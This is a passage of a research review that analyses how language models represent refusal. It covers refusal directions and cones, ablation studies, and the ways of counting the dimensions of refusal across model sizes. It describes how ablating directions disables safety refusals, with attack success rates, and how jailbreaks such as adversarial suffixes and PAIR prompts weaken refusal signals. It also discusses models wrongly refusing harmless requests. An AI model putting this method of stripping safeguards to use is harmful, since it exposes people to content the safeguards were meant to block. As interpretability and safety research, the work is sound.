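Ablating just one of the independent directions suppresses some refusals, so they are not full backups for one another. They are more like a and b in the toy model, where removing a leaves b unchanged but the model still answers, because b alone does not reach the refusal threshold. Whether this counts as two mechanisms or one depends on where in the network one looks, since two separate signals feed a single decision.

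Even so, the result contradicts a strict reading of the single-direction claim. Ablating an independent direction leaves the difference-in-means direction almost as strong as before, yet the model answers some requests it used to refuse. Something besides the difference-in-means direction must therefore affect the decision on those prompts, which the evidence from perpendicular directions and cones could not establish.

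### The shared targets

Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all their directions on the same targets, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They suggest using more varied targets, or letting a judge model reward any reply that achieves the desired behaviour. Winninger repeated the cone search on the Qwen3 family with even narrower targets, which were opening words such as "I", "As" and "Sure". Winninger switched off the models' reasoning mode so that replies would not begin with "Okay".

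Shared targets could make the count too low, because a loss based on particular sentences barely rewards a mechanism that produces a different kind of refusal, such as a warning or a change of subject.

They could also make it too high, which the researchers don't discuss, because the loss rewards any vector that brings out the target text, even through a normally dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be in a different type of experiment, which copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. On the CausalGym benchmark, copying one learned part of the state typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state.

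Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a network's state add up to the effect of the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way, and a training objective that rewards ever larger effects favors such a part. When they instead trained for the effect that the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. They also found learned directions that had an effect at places in the network where copying the whole state had no detectable effect.

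They didn't study refusal or ablation, but the ablation and addition terms reward larger effects in the same way. The retain term limits this only on harmless prompts under ablation. Ablating a single trained direction works about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, which was not optimised for its effect, so there is no sign of inflation in that case. The independent directions are compared only with random vectors, which are a weak baseline because training has not shaped them to have any effect.

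*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends using learned directions in the residual stream and checking them against more than the model's final behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues work in the residual stream and track how strongly the directions appear at each layer. They don't trace which parts of the model carry a direction's effect to the output, which would test more directly whether the mechanisms are separate.

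### Tracing the pathways

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the pathways, though for other directions. They compared three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B: one was the difference-in-means, one was trained on example replies, and one was trained on pairs of contrasting replies. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42.

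For each vector, they searched for the smallest set of connections between the model's components that could carry most of its effect. In Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of 8,790 connections recovered 85% of the effect of the difference-in-means vector, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. The sets for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the set for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Vectors that look nearly unrelated can therefore affect refusal through almost the same connections.

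This is the best evidence against treating different directions as different mechanisms, but it doesn't settle whether the independent directions are separate mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues did not train their vectors to be representationally independent, and they applied all three at the same layer. Two mechanisms could also share connections, because each connection carries a whole vector from one component to another and the mechanisms could use different parts of that vector.

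*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports evidence for separate refusal pathways in Gemma-2-9B. It splits refusal into one component linked to content-safety language and another linked to "meta-style deflection". These could belong to two distinct circuits, or to two classifiers that feed one shared stage where the model decides to refuse. To test which, the researchers ablated each component at different layers. Ablating the deflection component had an effect from layer 9 onward, while ablating the safety component had an effect only from layer 20, so they concluded that the circuits are distinct.

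The different starting points may indicate independent mechanisms, but two classifiers at different depths could produce them even if both fed the same final stage. By layer 31, ablating the safety component had also begun to affect the other kind of refusal, which hints that the pathways overlap near the output. Ablation at that layer also changed some replies from "I cannot" to warnings that the request was dangerous. Phrase matching could easily count such a warning as compliance, and a search built around one style of refusal would be unlikely to find the component that controls the style.

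## Different kinds of refusal and the directions they use

A direction can affect refusal in several ways. It may represent a feature of the request, such as a fictional setting, that makes refusal more or less likely. It may change only the wording of a refusal. It may also belong to a mechanism that could produce a refusal on its own, and only in that case would an extra direction mean an extra mechanism. For refusals of harmful requests, most of the extra directions studied so far look like inputs to one decision or variations in wording. Refusals that a model gives because its instructions tell it to refuse seem to work differently.

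### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying two kinds of exceptions: harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. In Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template that follows it. At each token, they computed separate averages of the activations for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then checked which average the exceptions were closer to.

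At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the other harmless ones. At the end of the template, both groups instead lay closer to the requests that the model handled the same way, by answering or refusing.

The difference-in-means at each token gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make Llama-3 refuse nearly all of them (94% for harmfulness, 100% for refusal), so counting refusals alone doesn't distinguish the two directions in that model. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction induced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

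To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers from "No" toward "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

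This is good evidence that the models represent harm separately from refusal. It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. Subtracting it on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", although the requests had not become more harmful, so the direction may simply push the model toward negative openings.

The harmfulness and refusal directions look more like stages of one process than two ways to refuse. The model detects harm by the end of the request and converts that signal into a refusal a few tokens later. Jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusal) can interfere at either stage. Adversarial suffixes generally lowered the refusal signal, sometimes while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive prompts sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too.

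Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are similar across them. For the same model and prompts, researchers could therefore count more dimensions at the end of the request than at the end of the template.

### Features that feed the decision

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared a model with itself before and after extra safety training. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training, and trained it further to refuse jailbreaks. The average harmfulness score of its replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they then fitted the linear formula that best predicts the new activation from the old one:

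x_after ≈ W x_before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes the change. A singular value decomposition splits W − I into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for.

The largest of these, called the dominant direction, predicted in later layers whether the model would refuse, and responded mainly to harmful subject matter. The smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and weakened the dominant direction, making refusal less likely. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and strengthened the dominant direction. Each of these effects was about a fifth the size of the effect that the earlier layer's dominant direction had on the later one.

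Another small direction responded to prompts that set an imaginary scene and demand a cheerful opening to the reply, as is typical of the PAIR jailbreak method. When Pan and colleagues removed this direction, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other jailbreaks. When they removed the dominant direction from a later layer, it stopped refusing altogether.

We would expect this if several detectors feed one decision. Removing a detector disables refusal for the prompts it detects, whereas removing the decision disables it for all of them. Pan and colleagues reasonably say that multiple directions "jointly" control safety behaviour, but their results don't show that any small direction could produce a refusal without going through the dominant one.

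The method finds only what the extra training changed, so it may miss features the model already had, such as the ability to recognise toxic text. Some of the directions are specific to jailbreaks, which is unsurprising because all the harmful training examples were jailbreaks. Pan and colleagues expect the number of such directions to rise with model size and with more complex training data, but they do not test either prediction.

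### Eleven categories of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons that have little to do with safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some concern harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that leave out necessary information, exceed the model's abilities, have no definite answer, or treat the model as a person ("humanizing" requests).

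Many of the difference-in-means directions computed for different categories of refusal differ substantially. The directions for hate speech and crime have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but a general safety direction and the direction for incomplete requests have a similarity of only 0.13. Sampling error can't explain this, because recomputing a direction from other prompts in the same category gave similarities above 0.95.

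Some of the differences probably come from the datasets. The direction for indeterminate requests has a similarity of 0.31 with a safety direction computed from the WildGuardMix dataset, but 0.72 with one computed from CoCoNot, the dataset that also supplied the indeterminate requests. CoCoNot has no matching harmless prompts, so the researchers borrowed them from WildGuardMix. Anything distinctive about CoCoNot's wording therefore ends up in both CoCoNot directions. The category labelled "over-refusal" contrasts the unsafe prompts in the XSTest test set with the safe ones, so its direction measures harm more than mistaken refusal.

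Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. Adding any of the eleven directions generally raised both refusal rates. At the strongest setting reported, Gemma refused 98% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that all the directions act as one "control knob" but differ in the style of refusal they produce. Adding the humanizing direction led to responses stressing that the model was an AI without feelings, and adding the direction for incomplete requests led to responses stating that it didn't understand.

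The single-direction model from the previous section could produce this result. Adding a direction that has only a small positive cosine similarity c to the one the language model uses works as well as adding any other, provided enough of it is added, but ablation has no adjustable strength. With c = 0.3, addition needs a little over three times the strength needed with the exact direction, while ablation removes only 9% of the signal.

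In Gemma, ablating the directions for crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics reduced the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 50% to zero, but ablating the four directions unrelated to safety left it at 34% to 45%. The claim that every direction gives nearly the same trade-off therefore holds for adding directions but not for ablating them.

One ablation result is harder to explain with a single control. Ablating the humanizing direction eliminated refusals of harmless prompts in both models, but Gemma still refused 45% of harmful prompts and Llama 64%. A single control could produce the Gemma result if the harmless prompts were only just above the refusal threshold, so that a small loss of signal stopped those refusals. But Llama had refused 50% of harmful prompts before the ablation, and removing part of a refusal signal shouldn't make a model refuse more.

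Ablation generally worked poorly on Llama. Removing the WildGuardMix safety direction lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts only from 50% to 38%, which Joad and colleagues interpret as a sign of redundant pathways.

That reading is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues used one direction to suppress safety refusals in the same model. The choice of direction, or where it was applied, may explain the failure just as well.

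Joad and colleagues looked for the shared control with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a set of 16,384. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. In Gemma, 591 features appeared on all eleven lists at an early layer, and 421 did at a late layer. They infer that the categories share a core of features, alongside a long tail of features for particular topics and styles. The overlap is probably somewhat inflated, since ten of the eleven categories used the same pool of harmless prompts.

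### Refusals for lack of knowledge

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a tighter comparison, using 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. In one template, the user asks how to find someone's phone number. A model should decline for lack of knowledge if the person is fictional, and on privacy grounds if the person is real and the number is private. Each version has a control with a different target, one the model can properly help with. Subtracting the control from its counterpart cancels most of the topic and wording.

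The resulting knowledge and safety directions have cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agree most. This held for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with and without extra refusal training. Careful matching gives a much higher similarity than the 0.31 that Joad and colleagues found between their WildGuardMix safety direction and their direction for indeterminate requests. This again suggests that some of the variety in their directions comes from the prompts.

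The overlap between safety refusals and knowledge refusals is uneven. A linear classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing through a shared component, and later layers supply the reason. The words that the directions favour support this distinction. In the tuned Llama, the shared direction promotes words like "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure", while the difference between the two directions separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". In their examples, adding the part specific to one type of refusal also changed the reason the model gave.

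The evidence for the timing is weaker. The knowledge and safety activations separate sharply only in the final layers, but the researchers didn't correct for the length of the activations, which tends to grow as each layer adds its output. The gap between the two classifiers already appears in early layers, so some of the information about why the model should refuse seems to be present long before the supposed second step.

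### Mistaken refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a request to classify the sentiment of a violent sentence. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that over-refusal has a different geometry from refusal of harmful requests. They gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks including translation and sentiment analysis, and computed a separate direction for each. The best single direction captured 79.7% of the set of harmful-refusal directions but only 46.9% of the over-refusal set.

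Ablating the general refusal direction lowered over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it lowered correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. A method that takes the task into account did better on both measures. It eliminated over-refusal and left correct refusals at 30%, though this was still less than half the original rate.

The difference in geometry is large only in Llama. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best single direction captured 78.9% of the harmful-refusal set and 74.6% of the over-refusal set, and in Gemma 3 4B the figures were 73.5% and 67.3%. Noise may account for part of the gap. Within each task, the refused harmless prompts lie close to the answered ones, so an over-refusal direction is a small difference between two averages, and random error can easily change where it points. The samples were also small, as the original five tasks produced only 48 over-refusals, all in translation and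 sentiment analysis.

Estimates of how far the two kinds of refusal overlap also vary widely. Maskey and colleagues report a cosine similarity between the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma 3 on their extended dataset. Joad and colleagues get about 0.10 from a similar comparison in an appendix. The two directions should differ somewhat even if a model has only one way to refuse. The usual harmful-refusal direction runs from harmless to harmful prompts, so it includes whatever represents harm, which a wrongly refused harmless prompt may lack.

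### Counting the directions needed for control

Most of these studies compare where directions point. Wang and colleagues instead ask how many directions it takes to control refusal, a number they call its steering dimensionality. For k directions, let S(k) be the share of replies in which an intervention has its intended effect and the text stays coherent. Refusal has steering dimensionality t if

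S(k+1) ≥ S(k) when k < t (monotonicity)

S(k) ≈ S(t) when k ≥ t (saturation)

and if t directions control it reliably. Both conditions have to hold for addition, which should induce refusal, and for ablation, which should suppress it. When t is 1, the monotonicity condition is empty, so the verdict depends on whether one direction already works well and further ones add little. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "little".

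The researchers applied this to two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For safety refusals, they paired 200 harmful prompts with harmless ones and took the difference in activations for each pair. For what they call refusal in general contexts, they used 200 harmless questions, each followed by either a refusing or a helpful response. They extracted one, two, three or five directions from each set of differences by three methods: principal component analysis, singular value decomposition, and K-means clustering. With one cluster, K-means gives the ordinary difference-in-means.

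They tested addition on 50 harmless requests and ablation on four sets of 50 prompts. One set contained plain harmful requests, and another added an instruction to refuse anything harmful. The other two sets included an instruction to refuse everything, one with harmful requests and the other with harmless ones.

Safety refusal appeared one-dimensional in both models. A single direction induced refusal nearly as well as five, and ablating a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt told the model to refuse them. In Qwen, ablating three or five directions worsened the score because replies became less coherent.

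In Llama, unlike in Qwen, only K-means and singular value decomposition gave effective control. That may be because principal component analysis subtracts the average before finding directions, and here the average is the difference-in-means itself. The success of different directions is consistent with a dimensionality of one, because the measure gives the smallest number of directions that suffices and doesn't count the alternatives.

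By contrast, even five directions drawn from the refusing and helpful responses did not reliably control instructed refusal. In Llama, the effect of addition mostly levelled off at three K-means directions, but ablation failed on all four sets of prompts. In Qwen, ablation changed whether the model refused but made the text much less coherent. Directions taken from safety refusals also did little to suppress instructed refusals.

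Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a much richer geometry. That may be true, but the failure of five directions doesn't show that more would succeed. The researchers may have extracted the wrong directions. They recorded activations at the end of each response, when the model had already refused or helped, and the difference between those two states need not be what made the model refuse. Refusing when instructed to is also a form of instruction following, and an intervention that stops a model from following instructions is likely to damage much of its other behavior, as it did in Qwen. The earlier result for Llama-2 is consistent with this, since ablation worked much less well there when a system prompt told the model to avoid harmful content.

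With one 3-billion-parameter model and one 8-billion-parameter model from different families, the study can't show whether steering dimensionality changes with size.

### One control or several mechanisms

Wollschläger and colleagues infer several mechanisms from directions that work independently, and Maskey and colleagues treat over-refusal and harmful refusal as distinct phenomena. Joad and colleagues and Son and colleagues favour a shared component with different styles or grounds attached. Part of the disagreement is about what "mechanism" means. For example, a model with five harm detectors and one refusal switch has six mechanisms if each part counts, but only one if a mechanism must be a complete route to refusal.

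For harmful requests, the idea that a single mechanism controls refusal explains more of the evidence than the idea that several do. It explains why one direction works across many kinds of harm, why adding more directions helps only a little, and why dissimilar directions increase refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. It also explains why a direction that induces refusal may do little to suppress it.

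Instructed refusals persist after Wang and colleagues remove the directions for safety refusal, so the model must have more than one mechanism for refusal. Other findings fit either several mechanisms or a single common control. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, the separation of harmfulness from refusal, and the direction specific to PAIR prompts could all be inputs to such a control.

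A more direct test would be to ablate each category's direction and count refusals in every category. Ablating a shared control should stop refusals in all categories, ablating an input should stop them only in its own category, and ablating a style should change only the wording. Pan and colleagues did this for one jailbreak pattern. Joad and colleagues had the directions needed for the full test, but they scored every ablation on the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would still ask for missing information after its direction for incomplete requests was ablated.

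## How the number of dimensions is counted

Researchers count the dimensions of refusal in two basic ways. Descriptive counts measure how widely a set of activations, or a set of directions computed from them, spreads over the residual stream. Causal counts measure how many directions control whether the model refuses. The two counts can differ a lot for the same model. For instance, Joad and colleagues computed eleven directions that differ in geometry but have much the same effect when added to the model's activations.

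### Counts from singular values

Most descriptive counts start from a matrix with one row per prompt, often the prompt's activation minus the average activation on harmless prompts. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value σ, ordered from largest to smallest. σ² is the sum of the rows' squared components along that direction.

The simplest count is the rank, the number of singular values above zero. It says little about real activations, because noise makes nearly all of them nonzero. Three other counts give less weight to the small ones:

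components for a share τ = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

stable rank = (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) / σ₁²

participation ratio = (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)² / (σ₁⁴ + … + σₙ⁴)

Suppose the singular values are 10, 3, 2 and 1. Their squares are 100, 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 114. The rank is 4, but the stable rank is 114/100 = 1.14, and the participation ratio is 114²/10,098, or about 1.29. The first component accounts for 87.7% of the total and the first two for 95.6%, so one component is enough for 80%, two for 95% and three for 99%. If all four singular values were equal, all these counts would be 4.

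| Count | What goes in | What comes out | Result for 10, 3, 2, 1 | Description or control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | A matrix of activations or directions | The number of nonzero singular values | 4 | Description |
| Components for a share of variance | The same matrix and a chosen share | The fewest components that reach the share | 1 for 80%, 2 for 95% | Description |
| Stable rank | The same matrix | The total relative to the largest component | 1.14 | Description |
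| Participation ratio | The same matrix | A count that weights components by size | 1.29 | Description |
| Largest cone | A model, prompts, target replies and a search method | The most basis vectors for which the search succeeded | None | Control |
| Directions to ablate | A model, prompts, an ordered list of directions, a judge and a threshold | The fewest directions whose removal passes the threshold | None | Control |

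None of the descriptive counts measures how strongly a direction affects refusal. In the example, the fourth direction holds less than 1% of the total, but refusal could depend entirely on it and the counts would be the same. Labunets, who uses stable rank, points out that a layer with a fairly high stable rank may have a refusal direction that barely affects behaviour, while another with a lower stable rank controls refusal strongly.

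Some published dimension counts are design choices rather than measurements. *EmoRSS* (2026), which presents a method for reducing mistaken refusals of emotional prompts, defines a 32-dimensional "refusal subspace" using the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that align best with one chosen direction. The method steers the model along a single direction inside that subspace.

### What the matrix contains

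The choice of matrix can matter more than the choice of formula. In the imaginary model from earlier, each harmful prompt combines a shared vector with one of ten equally common category vectors, all perpendicular and equally long. If only the shared vector makes the model refuse, ablating that one direction is enough to stop refusals.

The harmful activations, measured from the harmless average, have a stable rank of 1.8 and a participation ratio of 3.1. It takes six components to reach 80% of the total and nine to reach 95%. Subtracting the harmful average instead removes the shared vector and leaves nine equally large directions, so the stable rank and participation ratio both become 9. These nine directions describe differences in topic and have no effect on refusal.

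More varied prompts raise the descriptive counts further. For the same model, the stable rank after subtracting the average rises from 9 to 19 when the prompts cover twenty categories instead of ten. Counts from two models are therefore comparable only if researchers used the same prompts and treated the average the same way. Labunets computes stable rank without subtracting the harmful average, which leaves the refusal direction in the matrix and helps keep the number low.

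Language has a similar effect to topic. Winninger built a set of 720 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, French, Chinese and Japanese, partly because the mix makes activations span a larger subspace. Linear classifiers on the activations of Qwen3 8B soon reached more than 95% accuracy on a narrower set, mostly in English and heavy on cybersecurity, but did much worse on the varied set. The narrow set would probably also give a lower dimension count, and it would be hard to tell which set gives the model's "true" number.

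Maskey and colleagues report that over-refusals need substantially more principal components than harmful refusals to reach 80% of the variance, and suggest that ablating a few directions may therefore miss the over-refusal signal. This count is easy to misread because principal component analysis first subtracts the average, which removes whatever all the over-refusals have in common. The remaining variance includes differences between tasks and between individual prompts, which could need many components even if one shared direction caused every over-refusal.

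The choice of input can also lower the count. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to racial hate. Their matrix contained the classifiers' 55 weight vectors rather than activations. In every layer but one, a single component accounted for 95% of the total. The model could have one direction for harm, or all 55 classifiers could have relied on whatever distinguishes Alpaca's everyday instructions, since each contrasted ten harmful prompts with ten from Alpaca. The classifiers averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind and 65% on other datasets, which suggests that they had partly learned features specific to their training data.

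Shah and colleagues then removed each classifier's direction and trained a new classifier, which again reached high accuracy. One component therefore summarised the first set of classifiers but did not capture all the information about harm. This is not very surprising, because a classifier's weight vector can differ from the difference-in-means direction, which must be removed to eliminate all linear information.

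The single component also had little control over behaviour. On 100 harmful prompts, a judge model rated 89 of the unmodified model's replies safe, and 91 after the researchers ablated either the main component or all 55 directions. A difference of two replies could easily be noise. (The classifiers read the output of the attention part of each layer, so these results may not carry over exactly to the residual stream.)

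### Counts from interventions

Causal counts exclude directions along which activations vary without affecting refusal, but they depend on what the researchers searched for and what they accepted as success.

The dimension of the largest cone found is a lower bound on the number of dimensions that control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other regions of the activation space that also control refusal. If one model has a smaller cone than another, it may therefore be only because the search was less successful.

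An ablation count, by contrast, can be too high. Researchers remove one direction, then more, until the attack success rate passes a threshold. If they choose poor directions, they need more of them to reach it. Winninger's own method takes the directions along which a trained classifier's output changes fastest. On Qwen3 8B, ablating one, three and five of these directions gave success rates of 20%, 62% and 73%. The count is therefore two or three at a threshold of 50%, four or five at 70%, and more than five at 80%. Winninger's version of the cone search reached only 34% with five directions, so its count at 50% would be more than five for the same model.

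The count also depends on how fully a method ablates each direction. Winninger removes the first direction completely and the others in proportion to how much each contributes to the classifier. If the second direction contributes a tenth as much as the first, the method removes only a tenth of what the model writes along it. Completely removing fewer directions might have worked as well, though it might also have done more damage.

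Winninger's addition tests on the same model gave a much lower count, with one clear refusal direction and perhaps a second. Adding the first direction made Qwen3 8B refuse harmless requests. The second induced some refusals but soon produced nonsense, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. Winninger leaves open whether the difference comes from mistakes in the implementation or from a misunderstanding of the geometry. Wang and colleagues' definition of steering dimensionality does not allow such a difference, because one number has to hold for both tests.

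The measurement also depends on the judge. Winninger used two judges, one stricter than the other, and they agreed 84% of the time. If every disagreement ran in the same direction, the two success rates would differ by 16 percentage points, which could move a model across the threshold. Winninger calls measurement the study's critical problem.

### What biases comparisons across sizes

Judges may score small and large models differently under the same written criteria. According to Winninger, small models often agree to a harmful request but give a useless answer. In one example, Llama 3.2 1B is asked about robbing a bank electronically and writes a script that only prints jokes. If a judge requires harmful information, a small model could seem to need more ablated directions because it lacks the knowledge to answer.

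How firmly a model refuses also affects the causal counts, and can move them in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the model has a single refusal signal, and ablating any one of five perpendicular directions removes a fifth of it. If losing a fifth is enough to stop a refusal, the model has a five-dimensional cone and an ablation count of one. If the model stops refusing only after losing half the signal, the cone has at most two dimensions, and researchers would have to ablate three of the original five directions together. Safety training that only strengthened the signal would therefore shrink the cone and raise the ablation count, without adding any mechanism.

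Refusal dimensions can be reported as a count or as a share of the residual stream's width, and the count can rise with model size while the share falls. Among the Qwen 2.5 models that Wollschläger and colleagues studied, the smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and a width of 1,536, and the largest has 14 billion parameters and a width of 5,120. Five dimensions are 0.33% of the smaller width but only 0.10% of the larger. If the smaller model had five refusal dimensions and the larger had ten, the count would double but the share would fall to 0.20%. The larger model would need about 17 to match the smaller model's share.

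The absolute count is the better guide to how many directions someone would have to remove to disable refusal, regardless of the model's width. The relative count is better for judging whether refusal takes up more of the available space in larger models. That space may be much smaller than the full width, because activations don't fill the residual stream evenly.

Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions whose variance exceeded a small fixed cutoff. They found 57 to 63 such directions at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, about 1.5% of its width of 4,096. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has a width of 2,048, they found 116 to 139, or roughly 6% to 7%. The narrower model's higher count and share don't show that larger models use fewer dimensions, because the two models come from different families and the cutoff was absolute. Doubling all of a model's activations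 would raise the number of directions above the cutoff without changing their geometry, so the stable rank, the participation ratio and the number of components needed to explain a given share of the variance would stay the same.

The number of prompts also limits the count. Once the average is subtracted, 200 prompts can yield at most 199 dimensions, however wide the model is. Qwen's count of 139 is close enough to this limit that more prompts might have raised the count.

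### Random directions as a control

Removing any direction from every layer might disturb a model enough to change its replies, so researchers also test whether ablating the same number of random directions changes refusal. Winninger tried one, three and five random directions in the Qwen3 models. In the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, the attack success rate rose from 22% to 45%. Random ablation did not reduce refusal in the larger models, and refusal rates in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models were unchanged even with ten random directions. General disruption may therefore account for part of the effect of any ablation in the smallest model, while in the larger ones the chosen directions have an effect that random ones don't.

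Outperforming random directions is easy. In a residual stream of width d, k random perpendicular directions remove on average a share k/d of the squared length of any fixed signal. Five random directions remove 0.33% at a width of 1,536 and 0.10% at 5,120, the same figures as the relative counts above. Almost any direction with a modest similarity to the refusal direction would remove more, whether or not it belonged to a separate mechanism. Because random directions remove a smaller share as width grows, outperforming them means less in a large model.

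Activations also tend to vary little along a random direction, so ablating it removes little information. A harder control would draw random directions from the part of the space that activations occupy, or use the difference-in-means between two groups of prompts that have nothing to do with refusal. Researchers should also select the control directions the same way as the real ones, for example by comparing the best of five trained candidates with the best of five random ones.

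*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* also uses a size-matched control, but for coordinates instead of directions. The researchers kept only the small-valued coordinates of the refusal direction, 45% to 60% of the residual stream's coordinates, and ablated along the resulting vector. This had almost no effect on refusal in any of the four models, although using a similar number of large-valued coordinates had worked well. They conclude that a special sparse set of coordinates carries refusal. A simpler explanation is that the small-valued set contained less of the direction, despite having a similar number of coordinates. A vector built from a direction's smallest coordinates can have little similarity to the original, and ablating it would then remove little of the signal. In any case, finding how many coordinates one direction needs doesn't show how many refusal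 directions a model has.

### If refusal is not linear

All these counts assume that linear directions are the right units. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusal is nonlinear. If so, no count of linear directions would describe it completely.

Suppose a model refuses when two coordinates have the same sign and answers when their signs differ. The refused prompts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the answered ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to zero, so the difference-in-means is zero, and no single direction separates them. Ablating the whole plane would remove everything the model uses to tell the groups apart. A count of two would therefore give the correct size of the space to remove, but it wouldn't describe the rule that makes the model refuse.

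Linear counts can also be too high for curved shapes. Points on a circle differ in only one number, the angle, but the circle spans a plane, so its rank is two.

Hildebrandt and colleagues recorded activations on harmful and harmless prompts in six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families. They reduced the activations to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which is linear, and with t-SNE and UMAP, two nonlinear methods for visualising data. They scored the separation between harmful and harmless prompts by subtracting the average distance between the two groups from the average distance within them, after rescaling. A score of 0 means complete overlap, and −1 means very strong separation.

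At the best layer for each method, the linear scores ranged from −0.40 to −0.51, compared with −0.60 to −0.73 for t-SNE and −0.65 to −0.89 for UMAP. The gap was widest in Qwen2 1.5B, where principal component analysis scored −0.44 and UMAP scored −0.89. UMAP also showed smaller clusters among the harmful prompts, which the researchers think may reflect finer features.

These results are weak evidence that refusal is nonlinear. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep near neighbours together, which can turn two loose clouds of points into two tight ones. This would improve the score even if a flat boundary had separated the original clouds perfectly. Comparing linear and nonlinear classifiers on the original activations would have been a more direct test. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so the clusters may reflect topic or style. Without any intervention, we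 can't tell whether the model uses the curved structure to refuse.

Winninger offers a different argument for nonlinearity. The judge model Llama Guard 3 classified 91% of the English pairs and about 82% of the multilingual ones correctly, making it much more accurate than the linear classifiers on Qwen's activations. But Llama Guard takes the prompts themselves as input, so its advantage may come from information that Qwen lacks or doesn't represent at the layer in question. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show that Qwen represents the missing information nonlinearly.

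Refusal representations are probably somewhat nonlinear, since every layer of a transformer is nonlinear. But if removing one direction stops most refusals, any curved structure must either depend on that direction or account only for the refusals that remain, which limits how much nonlinearity can matter for controlling refusal.

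## How many directions matter in small and large models

Two studies vary model size within a single family, and both conclude that larger models use more dimensions for refusal, but they measure this differently. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen 2.5 models support larger refusal cones, which means they have more directions that each stop refusal on their own. Winninger found that larger Qwen3 models keep refusing until an attacker removes more directions, which means that removing a single direction is not enough. Models of nearly the same size also give very different results, so size is probably not the main cause of the Qwen3 pattern.

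### Refusal cones in Qwen 2.5

Wollschläger and colleagues trained cones of increasing dimension in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, then ablated directions sampled from each cone. As the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions had low attack success rates in every model, but performance fell more slowly in the larger models. The researchers conclude that larger models "appear to support" higher-dimensional cones. They don't set a cutoff for an acceptable cone in this comparison, so it shows a difference in how fast performance falls but not how many dimensions each model supports.

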